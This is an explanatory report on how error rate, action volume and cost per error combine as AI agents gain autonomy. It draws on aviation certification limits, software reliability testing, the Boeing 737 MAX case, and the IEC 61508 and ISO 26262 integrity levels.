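# Reliability requirements for AI systems given more autonomy and higher stakes

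## How error rate, number of actions and cost per error combine

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. Engineers set reliability targets for aircraft, reactors and railway signals, where a failure can kill people. Reliability now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because AI systems have begun to take actions as well as answer questions. An AI agent, a program built around an AI model that can run commands, edit files, send messages or move money, may take hundreds of actions on a single request without the user having to check any of them first.

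A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes per action. But people tend to give it longer tasks, wider permissions and weightier decisions, so it acts more often and each mistake can do more harm. Total harm falls only if the drop in error rate outweighs the combined increase in the number of actions and the harm per mistake.

### Expected harm

Call the number of actions in a given period N, the probability that any one action is wrong in a way that matters p, and the average harm done by one error C. Expected harm is their product:

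H = N × p × C

A system that takes 1,000 actions a day, with a 1% error rate and a cost of $5 per error, has an expected cost of $50 a day from errors. One can count whole tasks instead of actions, as long as all three quantities use the same unit.

The formula draws on a standard account of risk. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) breaks risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each set of answers forms a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole list of triplets. For one action, multiplying each scenario's probability by its damage and adding the results gives the expected harm, p × C. Multiplying this by N gives the total, H.

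Suppose an email assistant makes a slip that costs $1 to fix in 0.9% of messages, and sends a confidential file to the wrong client, at a cost of $100, in 0.1%. The error rate p is then 1%, the average cost per error C is $10.90, and the expected harm per message is about 11 cents. If the developers eliminated all the $1 slips, the error rate would fall tenfold, but expected harm would fall by only about 8%, because the average cost of the remaining errors would rise to $100. So p and C do not move independently, and a lower error rate does little to reduce expected harm if only the cheap errors are eliminated. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical, in which two file-management agents get the same accuracy score because each succeeds on 80% of tasks, although one misplaces documents when it fails and the other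 sometimes deletes them permanently.

H is an average, and Kaplan and Garrick objected to treating the average as the risk. They called the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $1. They preferred a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that bad. Rabanser and colleagues nonetheless credit Kaplan and Garrick with the "classical risk formulation" when they score an agent's safety by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. But they also worry that averaging can hide rare catastrophes, so they keep this safety score out of their overall average.

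The average loss is a good guide for a firm that absorbs many small, unrelated losses. It can be a poor guide when one error spreads everywhere at once or ruins the firm responsible, as in the software failures at the trading firm Knight Capital and the security company CrowdStrike.

### The growth condition

Suppose that N × C grows by some factor. H then rises unless p falls by at least the same factor.

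A system that takes one million actions a day, with a 1% error rate and a cost of $1 per error, causes $10,000 of expected harm a day. Its successor has an error rate of only 0.1%, so its owners give it ten million actions a day and tasks where an error costs $20. Expected harm rises twentyfold, to $200,000 a day, because the error rate fell tenfold while the number of actions multiplied by the cost per error grew 200-fold. To keep expected harm at $10,000 a day, the successor would need an error rate of 0.005%, or one error in 20,000 actions.

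If N × C doubles every year, the error rate p must halve every year to keep total harm constant. If a developer halves p only every eighteen months, then after three years N × C is eight times larger and p is four times smaller, so total harm has doubled.

### Nines, and what they count

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine cuts the error rate by a factor of ten. (Formally, the number of nines is −log₁₀ of the error rate, which makes 99.5% about 2.3 nines.) The scale shows differences that are easy to miss in percentages close to 100, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, which removes nine in ten errors. At six nines, a system errs once in a million actions, a proportion the Open University compares to about 30 seconds in a year. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to lead AI work at Tesla, calls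 the slow process of adding nines one at a time the "march of nines".

Every tenfold increase in N × C requires one more nine of reliability. The successor system above needed 2.3 more nines but gained only one.

A count of nines means little without a unit, such as per action or per hour. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% per action that takes 100 actions an hour will err about once every ten hours. If it runs ten times faster at the same error rate per action, it will err about once an hour. Errors per hour equal actions per hour times p, the error rate per action. People need to make this conversion when they compare an AI system's score per task with a machine's failure rate per hour. Kaplan and Garrick use both kinds of unit, occurrences per trial for a general course of action and occurrences per year for the unplanned shutdown of a power-plant turbine. In drug safety, *Aspects to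 consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends one probability calculation when investigators have counted patients and a different one when they have counted patient-years.

### Tasks of many steps

Many tasks succeed only if a whole chain of steps succeeds. Suppose that a task has n steps, that each goes wrong with probability p independently of the others, and that no error can be put right later. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then

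p(task) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This fall in whole-task success is called compounding. A system with a 1% error rate per step looks dependable over ten steps but fails nearly two times in three over a hundred. The diagonals of the table show that keeping the same success rate over ten times as many steps requires one more nine of reliability per step. Raising the success rate over the same number of steps also requires more reliable steps. A 1,000-step task succeeds half the time if each step fails about once in 1,400 tries, but it succeeds 99% of the time only if each step fails no more than about once in 100,000 tries.

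These calculations are a baseline, and real systems can differ from them. An agent that notices a failed command and tries again will do better than the formula predicts. If an early misreading makes every later step wrong, the errors are not independent, and the agent's results depend on how they cluster.

### What a clean record proves

The same expression shows how much a run of successes is worth. Suppose that testers put a system through n trials and see no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance at 5%:

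(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the statisticians' rule of three, which says that if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A run of 300 trials without a failure supports a claim of at most 1% failures, and 3,000 support 0.1%. Demonstrating six nines (99.9999% reliability) takes three million trials without a failure. A less reliable system can easily pass a shorter test by luck. As the table shows, a system that fails once in a thousand tries on average has a 37% chance of completing a thousand tries without a failure.

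Some people mistake a record with no failures for proof of safety. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) starts with a Canadian broadcast in which a proponent called the safety of a set of gas-pipeline joints "absolute" because no one had ever reported a failure there. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, was planned more carefully, on the calculation that seeing no liver problems in 1,250 patients would show only that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000.

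The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects never observed in trials, which can make those effects look more common than they are. Underestimating the rate is more dangerous. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. If nobody notices an AI system's mistake, it is recorded as a success, and 3/n then bounds only the rate of detected errors.

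The classical definition of reliability assumes a known mix of demands. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents have no such mix, since an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time. A thousand error-free runs on tidy test tasks therefore bound the error rate only for similar tasks. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with unforeseen scenarios by adding a category called "other" to the list and assessing its probability from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. That is better than leaving the category out, but the evidence is only as good as the match between past experience and future use, and an agent that has just received new permissions has little relevant experience.

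### Total harm, harm per action, and harm compared with people

Arguments about whether AI systems are "getting safer" often go wrong because people are measuring different things. Some ask whether total harm, H, is rising. Others look at the harm per action, p × C, or ask whether the system does less harm than the people it replaces would have done on the same work. The answers can differ, as they do for the two systems in the growth example.

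Total harm rose from $10,000 to $200,000 a day. Harm per action rose from one cent to two, even though the error rate fell tenfold, because each error cost twenty times as much. Had the cost per error stayed at $1, harm per action would have fallen tenfold and total harm would have stayed level. If human clerks get 0.5% of the same decisions wrong, at $20 per error, each human decision carries ten cents of expected harm against the machine's two, so the machine is five times safer per decision. If clerks had been making one million of these decisions a day, their mistakes would have cost $100,000, and giving those decisions to the machine cuts that to $20,000. The other nine million are decisions that nobody made when each required a clerk, and they add $180,000 of harm.

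That new work is worth doing if its benefits outweigh the harm from its errors. Comparison with people is irrelevant because no one would otherwise have done it. Kaplan and Garrick took this view of risk in general. They argued that a risk is acceptable only as part of the option with the best mix of cost, benefit and risk, and that it stops being acceptable if the same benefit is available more safely.

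In a 2015 column for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Dan Geer relays Eric Jardine's argument that raw counts of trouble in cyberspace can worsen while the normalized rates improve, and that the rates are the better basis for decisions. That seems right for a person deciding whether to use a service. It is much less convincing for an insurer, a regulator or a hospital that has to deal with every case, because its costs depend on the total number of cases.

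### When a person approves the output

The error rate that matters in all these sums is the rate of errors that take effect. With assistance, a person looks at each output and approves it first. With delegation, the output takes effect by itself. Kaplan and Garrick wrote risk, symbolically, as hazard divided by safeguards: the ocean is the same hazard to a rowboat and to the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, but the liner is a far better safeguard. A reviewer is a safeguard in just this sense. If the reviewer catches a share d of the errors, expected harm becomes

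H = N × p × (1 − d) × C

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors adds one nine of reliability. Without that reviewer, the system must make a tenth as many errors to keep the same rate of uncaught errors. Rabanser and colleagues call such a reviewer a "reliability backstop" and conclude that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They argue this from principle and do not measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which matters a good deal. A tired reviewer who catches half the errors adds only 0.3 of a nine, and one who catches typos but misses false figures adds even less, because the more serious errors get through.

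Reviewers limit the number of actions, N, as well as catching errors. Suppose a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends 12 seconds on each output, which comes to 10 cents an output and 2,400 outputs in an eight-hour day. With a 1% error rate, $20 of harm per error and a 90% catch rate, each review prevents 18 cents of harm and is worth paying for. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, each review prevents less than two cents of harm, and a sensible manager stops paying for it. The improved system without a reviewer lets through as many errors per action as the old system did with one, but review no longer limits it to 2,400 outputs a day. If volume grows to 240,000 outputs a day, expected daily harm rises from $48 to $4,800, and bringing it back to $48 would require another hundredfold cut in the error rate, to 0.001%.

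## Airliners: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators have set numerical limits on failure rates since the 1960s, when British officials did so for Concorde. The permitted rate falls as the potential harm rises, so the limit is much stricter for blank flight instruments than for a dead entertainment screen. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) last revised its version in August 2024. Its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024, AC 25.1309-1B) describes one acceptable way to show that a large aircraft's systems are safe enough, though manufacturers may propose others.

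### Five severity classes

Engineers begin by listing failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft that failures or mistakes can cause, such as the loss of every cockpit display while flying in cloud. They assign each condition to a severity class based on its effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else. The class determines the highest average probability per flight hour that the FAA normally accepts for that condition.

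| Severity class | Typical effect | FAA's term for the permitted probability | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or death or serious injury for a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ |
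| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ |

An "extremely improbable" failure condition is one that engineers do not expect ever to happen to any aircraft of the type. Because the limits are worded with "about," a calculated value up to three times the limit can still pass in the two strictest classes.

Each step up in severity from minor requires two more nines of reliability. This keeps expected harm, p × C, constant if each class is about a hundred times as harmful as the class below it. The FAA doesn't put a number on the harm in each class, so this is only one interpretation of the table, and it doesn't hold for the most severe class. "Multiple fatalities" means two or more, so an accident that kills two people and one that kills 300 fall under the same limit.

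Besides requiring a low calculated probability of catastrophe, the FAA forbids any design in which a single failure can cause one, however unlikely that failure is. Designers therefore rely on backups. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation holds only if no single cause can disable both channels, and the FAA treats a set of failures as one failure unless engineers can show that they are independent. Its examples of common causes include a sensor that feeds several systems, a lost power supply, leaking fluid and a maintenance error.

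Backups can also fail without anyone noticing, as when a standby pump seizes a month before it is needed. The FAA calls this a latent failure and tells designers to eliminate such failures where practical. Otherwise, one acceptable approach is to keep the product of the failure rate and the time the fault may go unnoticed below 1 in 1,000. If one further failure would then be catastrophic, its rate must be no more than about one in a million per hour, which brings the combined rate to one in a billion per hour.

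Time to detection matters as much as the failure rate. Suppose a hidden fault arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics check for it every ten flights, the fleet makes 70 flights while one failure away from catastrophe. Checking only every 10,000 flights raises that number to 70,000. The example comes from MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, whose author helped write the industry's manual on safety assessment. He also argues that the FAA garbled its formula for averaging these probabilities in the 2024 circular.

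### Where the billion came from

The one-in-a-billion limit goes back to the accident record. When British regulators certified Concorde, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that design hazards in aircraft systems caused 10% of them, and concluded that such accidents should happen less than once in ten million hours. At first they set no figure for individual catastrophic failure conditions, only this total. But adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved onerous, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

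10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values.

Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from a different figure of about four accidents per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. One tenth of that gives four system-related accidents per ten million hours. Regulators then set the target at one per ten million hours because a new standard ought to improve on the record. The target is therefore the same despite a fourfold difference in the starting data. The 10% and the 100 are both round guesses, and the limit is better understood as a policy choice supported by sensible arithmetic than as a measured boundary between safe and unsafe.

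The computer scientist John Rushby reaches the same number from the size of a fleet. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical subsystems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions, and the aim is for none to occur while the fleet is in service. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives each condition a 1% chance of occurring over the life of the fleet.

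A 1% chance fairly matches "not expected to happen" for a single condition, but it is less reassuring when 100 conditions each carry that chance. If every condition were exactly at its limit, the expected number of catastrophes over those ten million hours would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

### What happens when the fleet grows

Now suppose that the type sells well and the manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft instead of 100. The fleet flies 10⁸ hours, and the expected number of catastrophes becomes

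100 conditions × 10⁻⁹ per hour × 10⁸ hours = 10

The risk to a passenger on any one flight is unchanged, but to bring the number of crashes back to one, each failure condition would have to be ten times less likely, at 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The number of dangerous functions can grow too. When the FAA introduced its numerical limits in 1982, its main concern was that designers were adding safety-critical systems, which would create more ways to crash. A limit on each failure condition does not by itself limit the total risk. An aircraft with 200 catastrophic failure conditions is allowed twice the total risk of an aircraft with 100.

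Real aircraft do better than these sums suggest, mainly because few failure conditions are as probable as the limit allows. Designers must also ensure that no single failure is catastrophic, and a backup channel added for that reason can cut the calculated probability by several factors of ten. The calculations are also conservative. Engineers usually treat the bad weather an aircraft is designed for as certain, and they err on the safe side when data on component failures are poor. The assumed 100 conditions may also be too many, since Vincent notes that only a few conditions can lead to catastrophe at the level of the whole aircraft.

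The FAA warns against reading the limits as accident-rate goals. It does not accept a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen, and it attributes the safety record to fail-safe design and engineering judgment as well as the numbers. For an AI developer, adopting the 10⁻⁹ limit would therefore matter less than adopting the backups and the ban on single points of failure.

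### Why software has no failure rate

Metal fatigues and circuits burn out, so engineers can test many copies of a part and estimate how often it fails. Software does not wear out, but if it contains a mistake, every copy has that mistake from the day of release and fails when it receives inputs that trigger it.

Engineers can look for mistakes in a simple system's requirements, design and code by testing everything the system can do. The FAA accepts that this is impossible for complex, interconnected systems, because nobody can list all their states or run all the tests. Instead it relies on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting such mistakes that becomes more rigorous as the possible harm grows. The usual standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has five levels, from Level A for software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure condition to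 Level E for software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. At Level A, for instance, their tests must show that each condition in every decision in the code can by itself change that decision's outcome.

Meeting all 71 objectives for Level A does not yield a failure rate, so it does not show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The standard gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from measurements of the development process, because its drafters did not trust the predictions that existing techniques produced. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reproduces the passage.

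### Testing cannot reach a billion hours

The best-known argument against measuring such rates comes from two NASA researchers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from an objection to the whole idea of software reliability: a program is either correct or incorrect, so what could its failure rate mean? Their answer is that the outside world feeds the program inputs in an unpredictable order, so its failures arrive as if at random. If each input has a chance p of producing a failure, and the program handles K inputs per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

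P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

The compounding formula applies here too, with each input as a step. A flight-control program might read its inputs ten times a second, or 360,000 times on a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion, the error rate per input must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Checking this by running the program until it fails would take too long to be practical. A program that just meets the target fails once in about 10¹⁰ hours on average, so a single copy would take 1.14 million years to show one failure. Ten copies running in parallel would take about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. According to Butler and Finelli, test budgets rarely cover more than ten copies because the systems are so expensive. A sound estimate also needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

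Their target is slightly stricter than the FAA's because it allows one-in-a-billion odds of failure for a whole flight instead of an hour. Even the FAA's 10⁻⁹ per hour would, by the rule of three, take three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate with 95% confidence, or about 340,000 years for one copy running continuously.

### Extrapolating from bugs already fixed

When developers find a bug in a program, they fix it and test again, so failures become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it, with the aim of predicting the final version's failure rate without testing that version for long.

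Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% at the first recorded bug to 0.08% at the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the failure rate roughly fourfold. If the trend continued, the developers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs.

But they would have to find those bugs first. The model predicts that the 23rd bug will appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The extrapolation saves almost no time, because the last bugs that matter are by definition the ones that rarely appear.

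Faster testing helps only in special cases. If a system needs one input a minute, and engineers can run the tests a thousand times faster than real operation, the wait for the last bug drops to between 19 and 66 years. Flight controls need ten or more inputs a second, so engineers cannot get a similar speedup. Someone must also check whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it. All these figures are optimistic because they assume that a curve fitted to a handful of bugs stays accurate over another eleven or twelve nines of reliability.

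### Separate versions share mistakes

Redundancy turns mediocre hardware into very reliable hardware, so why not do the same with software? Several teams could write the same program separately, and a voting mechanism could take the majority answer. With three versions, the system then fails only when at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the chance that the vote goes wrong is about

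3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

per input. At one input a second, that comes to roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour, from three programs that engineers could actually test.

The reliability estimate depends on the assumption that failures are independent. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Two teams can misread the same ambiguous requirement or overlook the same awkward case, and physically separating the computers doesn't prevent these shared mistakes.

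Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers produced 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The researchers rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level, and later experiments by other groups had similar results.

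These were ordinary programs, much less reliable than flight software, and better programs might share fewer mistakes. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can settle this. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, a joint failure would occur about once in three billion hours. Suppose joint failures actually occur once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would then most likely show none, and the engineers would conclude that their system was about 300 times safer than it is. Experiments can reveal strong dependence between versions, but they cannot rule out weaker dependence that would still keep an airliner from meeting its reliability requirement.

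A second version may still catch many errors, but nobody can say how much it improves reliability. The same caution applies when one AI model checks another's work, especially if both learned from similar data.

Butler and Finelli saw two options and called neither very appealing. Regulators could relax the requirement to something testable, or give up on showing by experiment that a system meets it. In practice, aviation has chosen the second.

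### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* after considering a broader range of methods. These were reliability growth models, long tests of a fixed version, calculations based on redundancy, and arguments from good engineering practice. Each could support modest claims but not much stronger ones. Combining them helped, but still left engineers several orders of magnitude short of the reliability some real systems required. Littlewood and Strigini thought regulators should then choose openly between refusing the system, accepting it with limited confidence, and setting a less demanding target, at least for its early years in service. They regarded the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

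In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that they had bluntly paraphrased the aviation standard of the time as requiring a very low failure probability, acknowledging that no one could prove it, and accepting an insufficient method of certification. Some people called this a caricature. Others thought the impossibility of proof vindicated the standard, since demanding proof that nobody can supply would be pointless. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, arguing that when experts dispute which development practices make software safer, the question is still how likely a dangerous failure is after each, even if the answer is very uncertain.

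Twenty years later, they found their main message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but once a program has passed a billion simulated hours, the bigger worry is whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that checked the program's outputs was correct. They were also disappointed that the industry had collected so little evidence on how well its recommended practices work.

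Their most useful suggestion is that good development practice supports a claim that a program may be perfect, because it aims to remove every fault. It provides little evidence of how often an imperfect program would fail. Suppose engineers have good grounds for 99% confidence that a program contains no dangerous fault. Then the chance that such a fault ever causes a failure is at most 1%, whether the fleet flies ten million hours or ten billion. With a constant failure rate, by contrast, the chance of at least one failure rises as the number of actions grows. However, 99% confidence is hard to justify.

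Service history adds evidence slowly. A fleet that has flown 10⁸ hours without a catastrophic software failure supports a rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence, which is still thirty times the target rate. Even 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a century to reach the three billion failure-free hours that would support the target at the same confidence. The evidence also arrives only after passengers have taken the risk, and a major software update makes the old record weaker evidence about the new program.

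The FAA accepts service experience with an older system as part of the case for a new one only if their designs and operating conditions closely match. Vincent wants manufacturers to go further and continually check and update their safety assessments using the data that modern aircraft produce. He wrote in 2021 that no systematic process existed to confirm that the original assumptions stayed valid throughout an aircraft's life.

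### The Boeing 737 MAX

The safety case for the Boeing 737 MAX relied on an assumption about pilots that proved wrong. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

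Boeing's engineers had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major. They assumed that pilots would recognize the problem within seconds and counter it with a procedure they already knew. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested the nose-down movement in a simulator, but without the faulty sensor reading that would trigger it in reality. The test pilots therefore never faced the multiple alarms and conflicting instrument readings that the sensor fault would also cause.

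The severity class determined which requirements applied, so a better probability calculation could not have made up for the wrong class. A major failure condition may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a single failure may cause it. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic instead of major, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter, and the rule against single failures would have prevented the system from depending on one sensor.

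Such a mistake is easy to make because of how safety assessments treat the crew. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If specialists judge that the crew can recognize a warning and act on it without excessive workload, the analysis may treat the corrective action as successful. In effect, the analysis assumes that the crew will catch either all such failures or none, and a judgment that they will cope can lower a failure condition's severity by a class or two.

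The 2024 circular partly responds to this. It carries out a 2020 instruction from Congress, issued after the crashes, to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly. Manufacturers should now verify that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognize it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. They should also work out what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. This is an improvement, but the analysis still assigns no probability to the crew responding in time. Developers who count on a person to stop an AI agent's mistakes make the same kind of assumption, usually with less testing.

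### Machine learning

Development assurance is poorly suited to machine learning. In conventional software, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test it against that requirement. A neural network learns its behavior from training examples, and no one can identify which weights implement a given requirement. Engineers also can't argue that the network is free of errors, since one that recognizes runways from camera images will misread some of them in normal operation. Vincent expected aviation to need new methods for AI, but left open whether they would be an evolution or a revolution.

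In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI and invited comments. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint effort in 2019 to write a development standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The standard is meant to give engineers a recognized process for trained models, as DO-178C does for ordinary code.

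A process of this kind would still not show that a network meets 10⁻⁹. Designers can avoid having to show this by making the network's errors less severe. If a simple, conventionally certified monitor can detect a bad output and override it in time, a network error may count as major or minor, and the permitted error rate rises by several orders of magnitude. The monitor then has to meet the strict requirement, and its designers have to show that whatever causes the network's error will not also prevent the monitor from detecting it.

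## Plant protection and cars: failure targets that tighten when no human can step in

Aircraft engineers take the crew's ability to cope with a failure into account when they assign the failure's severity class. Car engineers score the driver's ability to cope separately, so their method shows how much a requirement tightens when no driver can help. Their standard is adapted from IEC 61508, a more general standard for plants and machinery.

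IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers safety functions, the specific actions a system must take to keep people from harm. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. If a worker lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the machine must cut power to the motor and stop the blade within a second. How reliably it must do so depends on whether a failure would bruise the worker's hand or amputate it, and on how often workers lift the cover.

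### Four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a permitted range of dangerous failure rates. A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from protecting people. If a shutdown system halts a plant needlessly, that counts as a safe failure.

| Level | Functions needed once a year or less: probability of failure on demand | Functions in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
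|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each level adds one nine of reliability. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year (8,760), and a yearly test roughly connects them. Suppose that a shutdown valve can seize without anyone noticing, at a rate of λ per hour, and that technicians test it every T hours. A valve that seizes will on average have been stuck for half the interval when the test reveals it, so the probability of failure on demand is about

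PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

If the valve develops one hidden failure per million hours and is tested every year, it fails on about one demand in 230, which meets SIL 2. With monthly tests, it fails on about one in 2,700, which meets SIL 3.

A second valve helps less when a single cause can disable both. If the two valves failed independently and were tested yearly, the chance of both being stuck when needed would be about 1 in 39,000. But the formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) include a factor, β, for the share of failures that disable both channels (here, the valves) at once. If β is 10%, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,200, and shared causes account for 95% of it.

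### From a tolerable accident rate to a level

Suppose that a chemical reactor overheats dangerously once every five years, and only an automatic shutdown can then prevent an explosion. The owner and the regulator agree to tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years. The highest acceptable probability of failure on demand is the tolerable accident rate divided by the demand rate:

(1/10,000 per year) ÷ (1/5 per year) = 1/2,000

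That is 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the shutdown system must meet SIL 3.

Now suppose an operator watches the temperature and cools the reactor by hand nine times in ten. The automatic system has to act only once in 50 years, and it is allowed to fail on one demand in 200, which is SIL 2. If the owner later stops staffing the control room, the requirement goes back to SIL 3, although the reactor and the shutdown system haven't changed. The calculation assumes that the operator and the system fail independently. If both rely on the same temperature sensor, a false reading can make both fail.

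The target for each shutdown system also tightens as the number of reactors grows. If the company builds ten without operators and still wants at most one explosion in 10,000 years across all of them, each shutdown system may fail only once in 20,000 demands, which is SIL 4. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ* describes SIL 3 as the highest level that a single programmable system can achieve, so the company would need a separate layer of protection. If it applied the original target to each reactor instead, it would accept one explosion per 1,000 years across the ten.

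### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, better known as ISO 26262, is the version for cars. Engineers take each hazard in each driving situation and score three factors:

- Severity runs from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries that may well be fatal.
- Exposure runs from E1 for situations a car is very unlikely to be in to E4 for common ones, such as driving at speed on a highway.
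- Controllability runs from C1, where people can easily avoid the harm, to C3, where they can hardly avoid it or can't at all.

The three scores determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the standard's lookup table, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. A potentially fatal hazard (S3) in a common situation (E4) is therefore ASIL B if drivers can easily control it and ASIL D if they can't.

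ISO 26262 also suggests hourly limits for random hardware failures that would defeat a safety goal:

| Level | Random hardware failures per hour |
|---|---|
| ASIL A | No target |
| ASIL B | Below 10⁻⁷ (recommended) |
| ASIL C | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| ASIL D | Below 10⁻⁸ |

Manufacturers may derive other targets from designs they already trust, and the suggested values are mainly for comparing designs. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* says that ISO 26262 is "not a reliability standard" and, unlike IEC 61508, sets no precise acceptable failure probabilities.

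### One fault, with and without a driver

Becker and colleagues did their assessment for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. They asked what level each hazard of a generic lane-keeping steering system would require at different degrees of automation. One hazard was that the system stops working without warning, for example because its control unit loses power. Another was that it steers too far and sends the car out of its lane.

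| Degree of automation | System stops without warning | System steers too far |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2: driver assistance, with the driver watching the road | ASIL B | ASIL D |
| Level 2: driver assistance whose design does not ensure that the driver watches the road | ASIL D | ASIL D |
| Level 3: the car drives itself, and a person takes over on request | ASIL D | ASIL D |
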